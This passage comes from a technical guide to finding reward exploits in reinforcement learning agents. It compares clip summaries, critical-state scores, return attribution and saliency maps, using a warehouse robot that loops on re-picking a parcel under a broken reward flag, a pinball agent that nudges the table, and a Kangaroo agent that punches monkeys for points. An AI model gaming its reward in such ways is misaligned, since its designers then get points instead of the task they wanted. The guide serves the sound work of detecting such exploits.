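1. At each step, it calculates I(s).
2. If the list has room, it adds the state. If the list is full, it adds the state only when I(s) exceeds the lowest importance on the list, and drops the state with that lowest value.
3. It saves a clip of the steps before and after each state it adds.
4. It then skips a fixed number of states so that clips don't overlap.

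Amir and Amir ran 50 episodes and kept five clips of 40 states each, including 10 after the important state. They skipped 50 states after adding each clip.

The five clips can be nearly identical if the most important states resemble one another. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already on the list. A less important state can stay on the list as long as no similar state is more important.

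Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that had learned Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play for them. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly beat HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

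People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In one comparison, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realize what it leaves out.

The method is still a standard baseline, for instance in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But Amir and Amir tested whether people could rank agents by skill, and none of their agents had a planted exploit.

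### Why the warehouse summary misses the loop

Suppose the robot passes an obstacle halfway along its 20-step walk to bay 3, and walking into it ends the episode. Bay 3 has a value of 95.5, calculated earlier with a discount factor of 0.99. Ten steps away, discounting and the time cost bring the value down to

0.99¹⁰ × 95.5 − 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) = 86.4 − 0.5 = 85.9

A collision gives a reward of −0.05 for that step and prevents any later reward, so its Q-value is −0.05. The Q-value gap beside the obstacle is therefore about 86.

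Suppose no action at bay 3 can cause a collision. The robot's worst action is then to step away, which only delays the loop by two steps and loses one pickup bonus, as in the earlier comparison of two actions. So the gap is about 2 points, even though the loop earns all the robot's positive reward.

HIGHLIGHTS would first fill its list with moments taken at 50-step intervals, mostly from the loop. After that, each walk past the obstacle would replace one of those moments. If every episode starts the same way, all five clips will eventually show the robot passing the obstacle. Each clip runs for ten more steps and stops just as the robot reaches bay 3.

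A viewer would see a robot steering competently towards a storage bay. Random clips would work better here because the walk takes only 20 steps, so any 40-step clip from a single episode includes at least 20 steps of the loop.

Letting each clip run ten steps longer would show five pickups of the same parcel, but only because this obstacle is close to the bay. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also keep the loop in this example, because once one clip shows the obstacle, clips of later passes can replace only that clip, not the clips of bay 3. If the route had several different hazards, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might still drop the loop.

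The gap is large at an exploit when a single wrong action would end the exploit. For example, if the obstacle stood beside bay 3, the gap in the loop would be about 96 and the summary would show the robot shuffling its parcel. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of the gap peaking next to a reward. In a small version of Pac-Man, some of the most important states were right beside the food, where eating it was worth much more than moving away.

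A lower discount factor can also reverse the ranking, because it shrinks the value of a reward ten steps away. The gap beside the obstacle falls from about 3.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 to about 1.7 at 0.87. The gap for lifting the parcel in the loop remains 2, since a wrong step still loses one bonus.

### Other ways to score a state

The lowest Q-value in a state may belong to an action that no sensible policy would consider. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-highest Q-value, instead of the lowest, from the highest. A state then counts as important only if the best action is clearly better than every alternative.

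*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average Q-value over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. This difference measures how much worse it would be to act at random than to take the best action.

To compare the three measures, suppose the robot has five actions in each state. Beside the obstacle, it can keep walking, stand still, make either of two moves that each delay it by two steps, or collide. At bay 3, it can lift the parcel, stand still, or make one of three moves that each delay it by two steps.

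| Measure | Beside the obstacle | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 86 | 2.0 |
| Best minus average | 18 | 1.4 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only the last measure puts the loop first, and the difference of 0.1 is too small to rely on with a learned value function.

Huang and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't need a value function: a state is critical when the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is low, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. Many trained policies always choose the same action in a given state, which would make every state critical, so the definition suits policies trained with a bonus for acting randomly. It would not single out the obstacle, because ruling out one disastrous action of five lowers the maximum entropy only from 1.61 to 1.39. Huang and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable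 in practice, because a policy may collect the bonus for randomness without really varying what it does.

Their first study suggests how people would react if a summary did include an exploit. They showed 72 people sets of hand-picked critical states from the game Pong, some with a deliberate error. Viewers trusted the policy much less when it took the wrong action in a critical state (p < 0.0001). Their trust did not fall significantly when the set left out a critical state or included a state that wasn't critical. Putting a parcel back on the shelf is a wrong action, so designers would probably notice it in a summary, but an omitted moment is harder to spot.

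For the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to drive on a simulated motorway. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the second policy failed in some simple traffic situations. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw either these states, random states or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but this difference was not significant.

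Huang and colleagues leave open what to do with a policy that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that such a policy will fail in unfamiliar situations. These states would also give a team investigating a surprisingly high return a reason to look for an exploit.

### Learning which steps determined the return

A Q-value gap measures how much one mistake would reduce the expected return, according to the policy's value function. Other methods start from the return and identify the steps it depended on.

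*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collects episodes from a trained agent and fits a model that predicts each episode's final reward. One part of the model captures similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The last part is a linear regression with a weight for every time step, and the steps with the largest weights count as the most important. The method needs only recorded states, actions and rewards.

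To test the weights, Guo and colleagues made agents act at random at the 30 steps that most often ranked as important. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the next-best method. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker, it cut the win rate by 35 points, but the next-best method cut it by 34.

EDGE would not work on the finished warehouse policy if every episode earns 170, because its regression would have no variation in return to explain. The designers would have to add episodes with different returns, perhaps from earlier checkpoints, and the regression weights would then describe a mixture of policies.

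*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training a second network to choose, at each step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network is rewarded for replacing more actions but must keep the total reward close to the original. The critical steps are those where it keeps the agent's action. Across ten tasks, the total reward with the replacements differed from the original by 5% on average and 15% at most.

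Cheng and colleagues then made agents act at random during the 10% of each episode that a method rated most critical. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Game | EDGE | Best minus average Q-value | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
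| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask did best in every game, though its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 was smaller than the variation between runs. EDGE's drop of 2.6 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass is hard to reconcile with the 35-point drop that Guo and colleagues reported. The two teams attacked different numbers of steps, which may explain part of the difference.

The middle column uses the measure that Huang and colleagues proposed. Cheng and colleagues also tested a method based on V(s) alone, which they credit to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues. But both of those teams compare the values of different actions, so the results for V(s) provide little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS.

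Asked which explanation best matched their intuition, 71% of 41 survey participants chose StateMask's for a near-optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. Participants did not have to diagnose anything. Matching intuition is a doubtful standard for explaining exploits, which are often counterintuitive.

In the warehouse, StateMask would mark most of the loop as critical. One random action at bay 3 lowers the return by only one or two points, but replacing all 180 actions there would eliminate nearly all of it, so the network could replace only a few. The obstacle would still be the highest-ranked single step, so the designers should look at the full set of critical steps and not just the top few.

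Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss steps whose good and bad effects on the total reward cancel out. The method also requires training another network, while EDGE needs only recordings. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) needs even less than EDGE. It predicts returns from video, then hides parts of the video to find the states on which the prediction depends.

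### Selecting clips that would show the exploit

The simplest remedy is to choose clips by the reward they contain. A 40-step clip of the loop earns 38 points. At one delivery every 25 steps, a 40-step clip of the intended task could include at most two pickups and two deliveries, for 22 points. If one reward term already stands out in the log, ranking clips by that term alone makes the two behaviors easier to tell apart.

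Choosing states by visit count would also find the loop, but it would miss a bug that gives a large reward once per episode. Ranking by reward would catch that bug but might miss an exploit that earns a little at every step, so it makes sense to take a few clips from each list. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise argues for choosing moments by more than the largest value gaps.

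Extra information about the chosen moments can't make up for a missing clip. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with component values, but the designers would still need a clip that shows bay 3.

Another approach chooses clips that let viewers reconstruct the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two models in which viewers either infer the agent's reward and work out what the agent would do next, or expect the agent to act as it did in similar states. In simulations, the summaries usually worked best when the same model was used to choose the clips and to interpret them. An experiment with 147 people suggested that viewers reason differently in different settings, so no single summary suits every task.

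This approach may not show the loop either. The walk to bay 3 already implies that the robot favors picking up a parcel sooner rather than later, so a step in the loop adds little to that inference.

### Showing where two policies disagree

If the designers have a policy they trust, they can look for states where it would act differently from the trained policy. Comparing separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the two is a poor way to find these states, because the same states are often important for two competent policies, and both act the same way in them. For example, a scripted warehouse policy would also avoid the obstacle, so its clips could look just like the trained robot's.

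Amitai and Amir's method runs one agent and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the two agents' choices differ, the method lets the second agent act for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds to the point of disagreement so the first agent can continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leading agent determines which states come up.

The method ranks disagreements by how far apart in value the two agents end up:

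importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents reach after the same number of steps. V is the sum of both agents' estimates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people, using agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, for all three pairs of agents. The advantage was less clear when 45 people had to describe how driving agents differed. Disagreements led to significantly better answers for one pair, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

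In the warehouse, the two policies disagree whenever the robot is holding the parcel at bay 3. The policy being inspected puts the parcel back, while the trusted policy sets off for the dock. Putting the parcel back is the exploit, and it happens about 90 times in an episode.

Amitai and Amir's ranking could still place this disagreement near the bottom. Suppose the trusted policy makes a delivery every 25 steps. Ten steps after the disagreement, the robot is still at bay 3 and the trusted policy is halfway to the dock. On the rescaled values, the robot's estimate is about 0.10 higher at the bay, and the trusted policy's estimate is about 0.09 higher on the way to the dock. These differences have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel when added, and the disagreement scores close to zero. The ranking works best when both agents have the same goal, and an agent that is exploiting the reward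 has a different goal from the trusted policy.

The designers can avoid the cancellation by measuring both futures with the draft reward. In the earlier calculations, the loop beats honest deliveries by about 56 points from bay 3 but only about 39 from the start of the episode. Alternatively, they can count how often each disagreement recurs, which would rank the one at bay 3 first.

### Letting people ask for clips

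In all these methods, a program selects what people see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that lets users request clips themselves. In a simulated motorway, for example, a user can ask for moments when the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The tool translates the user's menu choices into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded episodes for matches. An expert must first define the properties users can ask about.

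Amitai and colleagues tested the tool on a debugging task that resembles localization more closely than the earlier studies of skill did. They built faulty driving agents by joining two policies, with control switching from one to the other after a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane and position relative to another car. Thirteen people who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning had to find the trigger. Eight could query the agent's behaviour, and five watched up to 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had ranked by importance.

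In the first task, participants chose the trigger from four options. All eight people with the query tool identified it by querying each situation and watching what happened. Those with HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for a relevant clip, and they said their answers depended mainly on which triggers they had seen most often.

For the second faulty driver, participants watched two clips that included the fault, proposed a trigger and then used their tool to check it. Six of the eight people with the query tool revised their proposal. Four of those six improved their score, and the other two scored the same. Five of the eight identified the exact trigger at some point, and four of those five confirmed and submitted it.

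The HIGHLIGHTS users may have started with better hypotheses. At least three of the five had the right trigger in mind but gave it up for a vaguer answer that was only partly right. Amitai and colleagues also report that only one person in this group revised a hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with three people abandoning one. Some may have proposed several triggers at first and then dropped the right one. Participants complained that the clips varied too little to rule out wrong hypotheses, and also that they were too inconsistent to confirm the correct trigger.

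The study had only 13 participants, too few to estimate the difference between the tools reliably. The fault was also a change of policy rather than a flaw in the reward. Still, the results suggest that a fixed set of highlights can be a poor way to check a suspicion, even a correct one.

The warehouse designers could search for every clip in which the robot puts a parcel on a shelf and then lifts it again. The search would find the loop immediately. The same search at bay 5 would return nothing, so it would not show whether the flag works there.

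## Using saliency maps to find the feature the policy responds to

The clips show the robot going to bay 3, but not which feature of the bay it responds to. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the observation that affect the network's output, may help. Suppose the robot's observation is an overhead image of the warehouse, showing the shelves, the dock, the parcels, the robot itself and a painted marker at every bay.

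### Four ways to make a map

The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. A single backward pass through the network calculates, for every pixel, how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the resulting maps can be hard to interpret, because the changes with the largest effect may have no physical meaning, such as a scatter of odd pixels on an empty floor.

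Their alternative, a perturbation map, blurs a small patch of the picture and measures how the output changes:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

In the first line, I is the original picture, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so I′ is blurred at the chosen spot and unchanged elsewhere. In the second line, u is the list of action scores that the network converts into probabilities. To get S, the software squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the total. Replacing u with the value estimate V gives a map for the critic.

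Greydanus and colleagues centred a blur on every fifth pixel in each direction. Their frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so they ran the network on 256 altered copies of each frame.

An object map hides whole objects instead of round patches. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a version that finds known objects in the picture, paints over them with the background colour and measures the change in Q-values. The warehouse designers could use it to hide the parcel and the marker at bay 3 separately, provided they had thought to list the marker as an object.

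Relevance propagation works backwards from the output and divides it among the inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use the rule

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j, and R is a neuron's share of the output. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The software repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose shares add up to the original output. A gradient map measures which small changes would alter the output, while a relevance map estimates which pixels produced it.

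### Blurring bay 3 and the dock

On the way to bay 3, the robot reaches a junction where it can turn towards the bay, carry straight on or turn back. The designers blur one part of the picture at a time and record the scores for the three moves.

| Picture | Scores (turn, straight on, back) | Probability of turning towards bay 3 | Saliency S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | |
| Bay 3 blurred | 1, 2, 0 | 24% | 5 |
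| Dock blurred | 3.9, 1, 0 | 93% | 0.005 |

Blurring bay 3 lowers the first score by 3 and raises the second by 1, so S = ½(3² + 1²) = 5. The most likely action is now to walk straight past the turning. Blurring the dock makes almost no difference, which is odd because the robot's job is to take parcels there.

The probabilities are worth checking alongside S, because a blur that added 1 to all three scores would make S 1.5 without changing the probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores anyway because they gave sharper maps.

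The blurred patch contains the shelf, the parcel and the painted marker, so the policy may still be responding to any of them. It may have learned to recognize the marker, or to head for a shelf in that part of the picture regardless of its marker. The policy can't observe the "already paid" flag, but it could respond to the flag indirectly if something visible, such as the parcel's position on the shelf, changed when the flag reset.

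A dark patch at bay 3 would not have ruled out the bay either. A robot that has memorized a route needs only its current position along it, so the map might highlight only the robot.

The map in the table describes the policy's choice of action and contains no information about reward terms. If the designers have fitted component value functions that take the picture as input, they can replace u in the formula with the pickup component. A bright patch at bay 3 would then link that bay to the pickup term, though not to the broken flag.

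### The pinball agent that ignored its flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an agent that scored above human level in the Atari game Video Pinball without using the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. It first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which won an extra ball. Then it moved the ball back and forth through a second pipe on the left for as long as it could, scoring each time.

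At first, the relevance maps highlighted the ball, the right-hand pipe, and the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance shifted from the icons to the left-hand pipe. The flippers had almost no relevance throughout.

Lapuschkin and colleagues report that they noticed the maps first. After long training, the relevance had shrunk to a few pixels around the high-scoring switches, which led them to inspect the games where this happened. They could see most of the exploit in the recording, where the ball passes through the same pipe again and again while the flippers stay still. Counting the agent's actions would have revealed the nudging too.

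The saliency map added evidence that the flippers didn't influence the agent's decisions, which is hard to establish by watching the agent play. It also suggested that the agent used the icons to track its progress, but the researchers did not report erasing the icons to check. They concede that people might reach the same conclusions by watching, but argue that this would take many more games, a claim they did not test on viewers.

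The map also could not show the tilt limit, the rule that made the exploit possible, because it is in the game's code and not on the screen. The researchers needed to know the rules of pinball to understand why the nudging worked.

The same study did test a saliency map of an image classifier. The map highlighted a photographer's source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map alone that the classifier relied on the tag.

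Examining thousands of maps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups, and in two of them the classifier relied on the source tag. The program also showed that a second classifier relied on the padding around aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had missed when they checked the maps by eye. The same method could separate a policy's walk to bay 3 from its loop, if the maps differ enough.

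### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues planted a known shortcut and checked whether their perturbation-based saliency maps revealed it. They added a row of pixels, one for each action, to the top of each Atari frame. For one group of agents, the brightest pixel marked the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. For a control group, the pixels had random values. Both groups learned to copy the expert's actions on three games, and all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the added pixels only for the agents that could use them as hints.

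They then showed 31 students video of two Breakout agents, first without the saliency maps and then with them. After the plain video, 15 students thought the agent with useful hints had the more robust strategy, 11 chose the control agent, and 5 could not tell. With the maps, 8 chose the agent with useful hints, 18 chose the control agent, and 5 could not tell. When asked what the agent with useful hints mainly used to make its decisions, 21 students said the ball after the plain video, and 21 said the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

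This is good evidence that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in an agent's behaviour, but it is an easy case. The pixels were in a corner of the screen that had no other use, and the correct answer was a location. The warehouse designers have to separate several features in the same location. All the students saw the plain video first, so some may have improved just because they were watching the agents again. The agents had also learned by imitation, so they had no reward to exploit.

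In another of the team's cases, Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the saliency maps showed sensitivity to the maze's corridors but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the scoring, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. They concluded that the agents had too little feedback to learn that ghosts were dangerous, but did not report adding a penalty to see whether the agents improved. Although the case involves a weak policy and a missing penalty rather than unexpectedly high reward, it is a rare published example of a saliency map leading researchers to a gap in a reward function.

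### What the CoinRun critic responded to

Maps of the critic's output show which features raise or lower its estimate of future reward. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made such maps for an agent playing CoinRun. The agent received a reward only for collecting the coin at the end of a level, so the critic's estimate was close to the probability of finishing the level.

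Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which address a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose an output equals a feature's value until the feature reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the feature is at 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would not highlight the feature even though it accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiply it by 2, so the full output of 1 is attributed to the feature. Hilton and colleagues applied this method to a hidden layer of the network, where separate groups of neurons responded to coins, enemies and spinning saws.

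A search for moments with unusually large prediction errors found cases where the network had misidentified objects. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, and attribution traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had treated as a coin. In another, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a saw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

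Hilton and colleagues then checked their labels by editing the network's weights to remove one feature at a time. The table shows how often each obstacle made the agent fail, over 10,000 levels per row.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
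| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the predicted effects, so the labels were largely right, but they were incomplete. Removing the saw feature caused only about two-fifths as many extra saw failures as making the saws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws, which a map of that one feature would not have shown.

The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Long walls and coins both appear at the end of a level. If seeing them together should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The predictions would be the same, but in the second case the wall would look unfavorable.

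The method also worked much worse on agents trained on few levels. Two researchers judged about 84% of the features interpretable, on average, in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20% in networks trained on 100. Their ratings were subjective and sometimes differed widely. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the method will work well on the warehouse robot, which has trained on a single layout and could have memorized it.

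A coin highlighted on the critic's saliency map doesn't prove that the policy pursues coins. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, this network ignored it, as their own agents had.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from extra runs of the game.

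Eight of the untested claims came from Greydanus and colleagues. In Pong, for instance, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, even as the ball approached. They inferred that the agent had memorized a precise series of moves that beat its predictable opponent. They may well be right, but they could have tested this by making the opponent less predictable.

Atrey and colleagues' deeper objection is that saliency maps are made by altering pixels, while the explanations drawn from them are about objects and rules. Blurring a frame produces an image the game could never draw, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. They recommend changing the game's internal state instead, such as the position of a wall, and letting the game draw the new frame. The network then receives an ordinary frame in which everything else is consistent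 with the change.

In the warehouse, blurring bay 3 removes the shelf, marker and parcel from the picture, but all three remain in the simulator. Moving the marker in the simulator changes only one feature and gives the network a picture that could really occur. The researchers warn that such changes can also alter too much. For example, moving the robot to another bay would change both the marker beside it and its distance from the dock.

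They tried this approach on three hypotheses about Atari agents, using versions of two games that let them edit the state.

Breakout agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. The tunnel often lights up on saliency maps, and many people have concluded that the agent aims at tunnels. Researchers tested this by moving the bricks sideways, expecting the bright patch to follow the tunnel if the conclusion was right. The patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. It also wasn't preserved when the bricks, ball and paddle were reflected together. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that the agent had a general ability to recognize tunnels. The test compared maps rather than shots, so the agent might still have aimed at some of the moved tunnels.

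The second case involved the score display in Amidar, a maze game where the player avoids enemies. The display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to guide its route, since the game is predictable and each score tends to occur at the same point. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, or counting down from 3,000.

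All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. The random numbers and resets did the most harm. In the saliency map, the brightness of the score display stayed close to its original pattern under every change. The map therefore correctly showed that the policy depended on the display, but it did not show which changes would matter.

In this case, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency for object maps ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The main text describes only one of them as significant, but the appendix table lists very small p-values for three. Regardless of significance, all four are too weak for the map to be a useful guide to the damage.

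In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to the researchers to grow brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. The researchers measured the brightness of five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames. On the object maps, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction, and nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. On the perturbation maps, closer enemies tended weakly to be brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, although the researchers reported no correlation in the text. Moving the enemies removed most of that pattern too.

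These tests show that plausible saliency claims can be wrong, but they covered only one kind of agent on two games, so they don't show how often this happens. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim so that it links a bright feature to something the agent has learned and to a behaviour that follows. For the warehouse, one claim is that the marker at bay 3 is bright because the policy has learned to recognize it, so the robot will go wherever the marker goes. A rival claim is that the policy has learned the bay's position, so the robot will go to bay 3 even without the marker.

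### When a sensible map hides a shortcut

A map can also look reassuring when the policy relies on the wrong feature. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied Pong agents whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as most people would expect from a competent player. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

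The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle. The maps had highlighted that paddle, but they didn't show that the agents couldn't play well without it. Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar to the agents, which may account for some of the drop.

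Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building a different kind of agent, whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named objects and the distances between them. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent learned to play both with and without a visible opponent.

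They also used such agents on Kangaroo, a game where the reward itself is flawed. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Ordinary agents scored well without finishing the level. An extra reward for getting closer to the joey led the new agents to finish it. A decision tree is more precise than a saliency map because it contains the actual rule. But a team that already has a trained neural network would have to train a new policy to get a tree, and the new policy may not have the same exploit.

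### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to answer Atrey and colleagues' criticisms while keeping the maps. They label the objects in 50 pictures, add up the saliency inside each object and calculate each object's share of the total. They repeat this with the same pictures at checkpoints throughout training, so any change in the shares must come from the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the main results with other kinds of map, and check each finding against behaviour.

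In Breakout, saliency maps correctly predicted which agents would fail after a visual change and which change would cause the failure. Agents trained with two algorithms that learn Q-values had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a critic together. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-value agents' scores fell almost to zero, while the actor-critic agents' scores barely moved. Changing the score display or the wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

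A second experiment varied the reward in Pong. In one version, a second ball had no effect on the score, while in another, hitting it earned points. The saliency of the two balls differed clearly between the versions. When agents could reach only one ball, they mostly chose the one with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with the worthless ball still showed some saliency on it and sometimes went for it. Beylier and colleagues call this an unintended strategy, but it wasn't an exploit, because the ball earned the agents nothing.

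Their third example is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, and its policy relied more on its joint positions than on vision. The researchers suspected that it had memorized where the buttons were. When they trained other agents with buttons that moved, the buttons had higher saliency (p = 0.009). But those agents barely learned the task, averaging −4.5 against the original agents' 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test.

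The choice of saliency map can change the result. When Lapuschkin and colleagues followed six Breakout networks through training, relevance maps showed growing emphasis on the tunnel from about the 50th of 200 training stages, while gradient maps of the same networks showed no response to it. The difference may come from what the two methods measure, but a designer with only the gradient maps would have missed the change.

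For the warehouse, the designers could label the dock, the bays, the parcels and the robot, then compare the four checkpoints. If the dock's share fell and bay 3's rose between the 50% and 75% checkpoints, the change would coincide with when the robot began to abandon deliveries. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the labels. If the designers labeled each bay as one object, they could not distinguish its marker's share from its shelf's, and relations such as the distance to the dock don't belong to any single object.

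### Recent tests with a planted shortcut

The cleanest recent tests use image classifiers, where researchers can plant a shortcut and measure whether the map highlights it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network to associate a small white square in the corner of a picture with cars. On pictures containing the square, the brightest point of a basic saliency map fell inside the square 96% of the time. Grad-CAM, a method that combines gradients over larger regions of the picture, placed its brightest point there 100% of the time.

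On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 56% of the time with the basic map and 92% with Grad-CAM. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the network still relies on that corner, which is reasonable, since the square's absence is also information. But someone who didn't already know about the square would see a bright patch with nothing in it. Similarly, the patch at bay 3 might stay bright after the designers removed the marker, and they could wrongly conclude that the marker had never mattered.

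*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces a classifier's mistake to regions of the training pictures. The experimenters added a patch to test pictures of ships, and a classifier trained with the patch increasingly mistook them for dogs. The more common the patch had been in training, the larger the share of the attribution inside it. A rare shortcut is therefore harder to locate this way, although it has less effect on the classifier.

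Both tests had a single visible shortcut in a known place, and neither involved a policy trained on rewards.

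## Testing the suspected cause by changing the reward or the environment

From the saliency maps, the designers couldn't tell whether the robot heads for the marker at bay 3 or for the bay's position. They also suspect that the broken flag makes the trip worthwhile. They can't settle either question by watching the robot, because the marker and the fault have always been at the same position. In an intervention test, designers change one suspected cause and check what happens to the return or the behaviour.

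The fastest test is to rescore old recordings, which takes seconds. Running the trained policy in an altered warehouse takes minutes. The other two tests, changing the reward and repairing the environment, both require retraining the policy, which can take hours or days.

### Rescoring recorded trajectories

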